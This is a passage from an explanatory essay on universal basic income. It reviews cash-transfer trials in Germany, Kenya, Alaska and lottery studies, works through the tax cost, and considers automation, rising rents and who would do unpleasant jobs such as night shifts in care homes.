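| Germany | 107 adults living alone | €1,200 a month | 3 years | Same employment, 1.3 fewer hours a week |
| Kenya | Every adult in 44 villages | $0.75 a day | 12 years | Same hours, more self-employment |
| Alaska | Almost all residents | About $2,000 a year | Permanent | Between no change and a small fall |
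| Swedish lotteries | Prize winners | Varied | Lump sums or 10–50 years | Earnings fall by 1.1 per cent of the prize a year |
| US lotteries | Prize winners | Varied | Mostly lump sums | Earnings fall by 2.3 per cent of the prize a year |

Larger and longer-lasting payments reduce work more, at least in rich countries. In poor countries, cash can also remove an obstacle to working, and this effect may outweigh the wish for more free time. Payments to a whole community create local demand that payments to scattered individuals don't. None of these payments led to anything like the mass withdrawal from work that sceptics fear, but none gave a whole population enough to live on permanently.

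Almost all of the money also came from outside the groups that received it. Around 140,000 private donors paid for the German trial, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*. Recipients were therefore not taxed to fund their own payments. They also spent the money in ordinary shops, where other people worked for wages, so the trials did not test an economy without money, though they are good tests of whether people can live without earning.

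### What a basic income would cost

Suppose a country's income is $40,000 per person, counting children, and everyone receives $10,000 a year. That is a quarter of average income, so the payments add up to a quarter of national income. A 25 per cent tax on all income would pay for it. Five people could stand for the whole country:

| Income before | Tax at 25 per cent | Payment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
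| $5,000 | $1,250 | $10,000 | +$8,750 |
| $15,000 | $3,750 | $10,000 | +$6,250 |
| $25,000 | $6,250 | $10,000 | +$3,750 |
| $45,000 | $11,250 | $10,000 | −$1,250 |
| $110,000 | $27,500 | $10,000 | −$17,500 |

The government raises and pays out $50,000, but much of it goes back to the people who paid it. Only $18,750, about 9 per cent of total income, moves from richer to poorer people. Advocates tend to quote the smaller figure and opponents the larger one. The smaller figure better measures what richer people give up, but the larger one determines the tax rate, which affects how much everyone gains from an extra hour of work.

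Rich countries already collect about 34 per cent of national income in tax, so the total would be about 59 per cent. If people then worked less and national income fell by a tenth, the government would need nearly 66 per cent of what remained. It could save money by abolishing existing benefits, but a disabled person whose present benefit is worth more than $10,000 would be worse off.

The trials don't show how people would respond to such a tax. The person on $40,000 would get a payment and a tax bill of the same size, so there would be no income effect, but they would keep 25 cents less of each extra dollar. Finland's experiment was close to the reverse. It let unemployed people keep 23 percentage points more of their pay, and they worked no more than before. This is mildly reassuring, but people who have been out of work for a while often have few job offers, and a dentist deciding whether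 to work on Fridays might respond quite differently.

If machines raised output tenfold, to $400,000 a person at today's prices, paying everyone $10,000 a year would cost only 2.5 per cent of national income. If voters insisted that the payment stay at a quarter of average income, it would still cost 25 per cent, but each person would receive $100,000 a year. So abundance makes subsistence cheap to guarantee, provided that people's idea of subsistence grows more slowly than output.

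It would also matter less if people stopped working, because in Restrepo's model labour eventually adds only a very small share of output. For the same reason, the tax would have to fall on the owners of the machines.

### Why rent could absorb the payment

This calculation assumes that everything becomes cheap together, but land won't. Suppose the $10,000 covers $4,000 of rent and $6,000 of other things. Machines cut the price of the other things by 90 per cent, while total spending and rents stay the same in dollars. Subsistence then costs $4,600, of which 87 per cent is rent. If people use some of the money they save to bid for better-located homes and rents double, subsistence costs $8,600 and most of the gain goes to landowners.

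The payment can also raise rents, just as higher incomes would raise the price of Stockholm's waterfront flats. Musk's "universal high income" would have this problem wherever builders couldn't add enough homes.

The Kenyan trial offers a hint of this. Banerjee and colleagues found no clear change in the price of ordinary goods, which traders can bring in from elsewhere. But villagers' estimates of their land's value rose by more than the total cash they had received. Part of the rise reflected new buildings, and part probably reflected villages becoming better places to live. Land there is rarely sold, so nobody knows whether buyers would have paid those prices.

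### Who would do the unpleasant jobs

If people worked 5 per cent less, a typical American would take about two more weeks off a year, and most employers could cope. But people would probably not cut back evenly. Someone who can live without a wage has more reason to quit night shifts in a care home than a job designing gardens.

Trials that pay scattered individuals can't show how employers would respond if everyone received the money, since a care home that loses one cleaner can hire another who wasn't paid by the trial. The Kenyan trial is more informative because it paid whole villages. Villagers did less farm work for other people, wages in farming and building rose, and workers from outside the villages apparently took the jobs. Rich states also rely on outside workers, on a larger scale. In Qatar, where the government spends generously on its citizens, foreigners make up about 95 per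 cent of the workforce. This can't work for the whole world, because it depends on workers who don't get the income.

Higher pay is the simplest alternative. Suppose a care home has 50 residents and 30 care workers on $28,000 a year, and has to offer $38,000 to keep them once they have a basic income. The raise would cost $300,000 a year, or $6,000 per resident. Much unpleasant work is cheap today because the people who do it have few alternatives, so part of the cost of a basic income would appear in the price of cleaning and care instead of in taxes. These workers would still earn wages, but they would not be wage labourers, because they could afford to leave.

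Rotation would spread the unpopular work itself instead of its cost. If unpopular jobs made up 5 per cent of all work, each person's share would be under two hours in a 35-hour week. Bookchin favoured this, and kibbutz members took turns in the dining-hall kitchen. It suits washing dishes much better than repairing sewers, which takes training. Until 2011, young German men who refused military service had to work for some months in hospitals, care homes and similar places, so a large country can organise something similar. But the German state could punish men who refused this service too. If a society stopped the income of anyone who missed a shift, that income would no longer be unconditional, and if it used fines or prison, it would be replacing the pressure to earn with conscription.

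Higher wages would also encourage employers to buy machines. If a cleaning robot costs $30,000 a year and does one person's work, it would save an employer nothing when a cleaner costs $28,000, but $8,000 a year if that rose to $38,000. A basic income could therefore bring in the machines Bookchin wanted without abolishing profit.

Care home work is still hard for robots, so a country might well find that AI had taken over many of its pleasant office jobs while it still needed people to work nights in care homes. It would then have the money for a basic income, but it would have to pay care workers enough that they chose to do the job.
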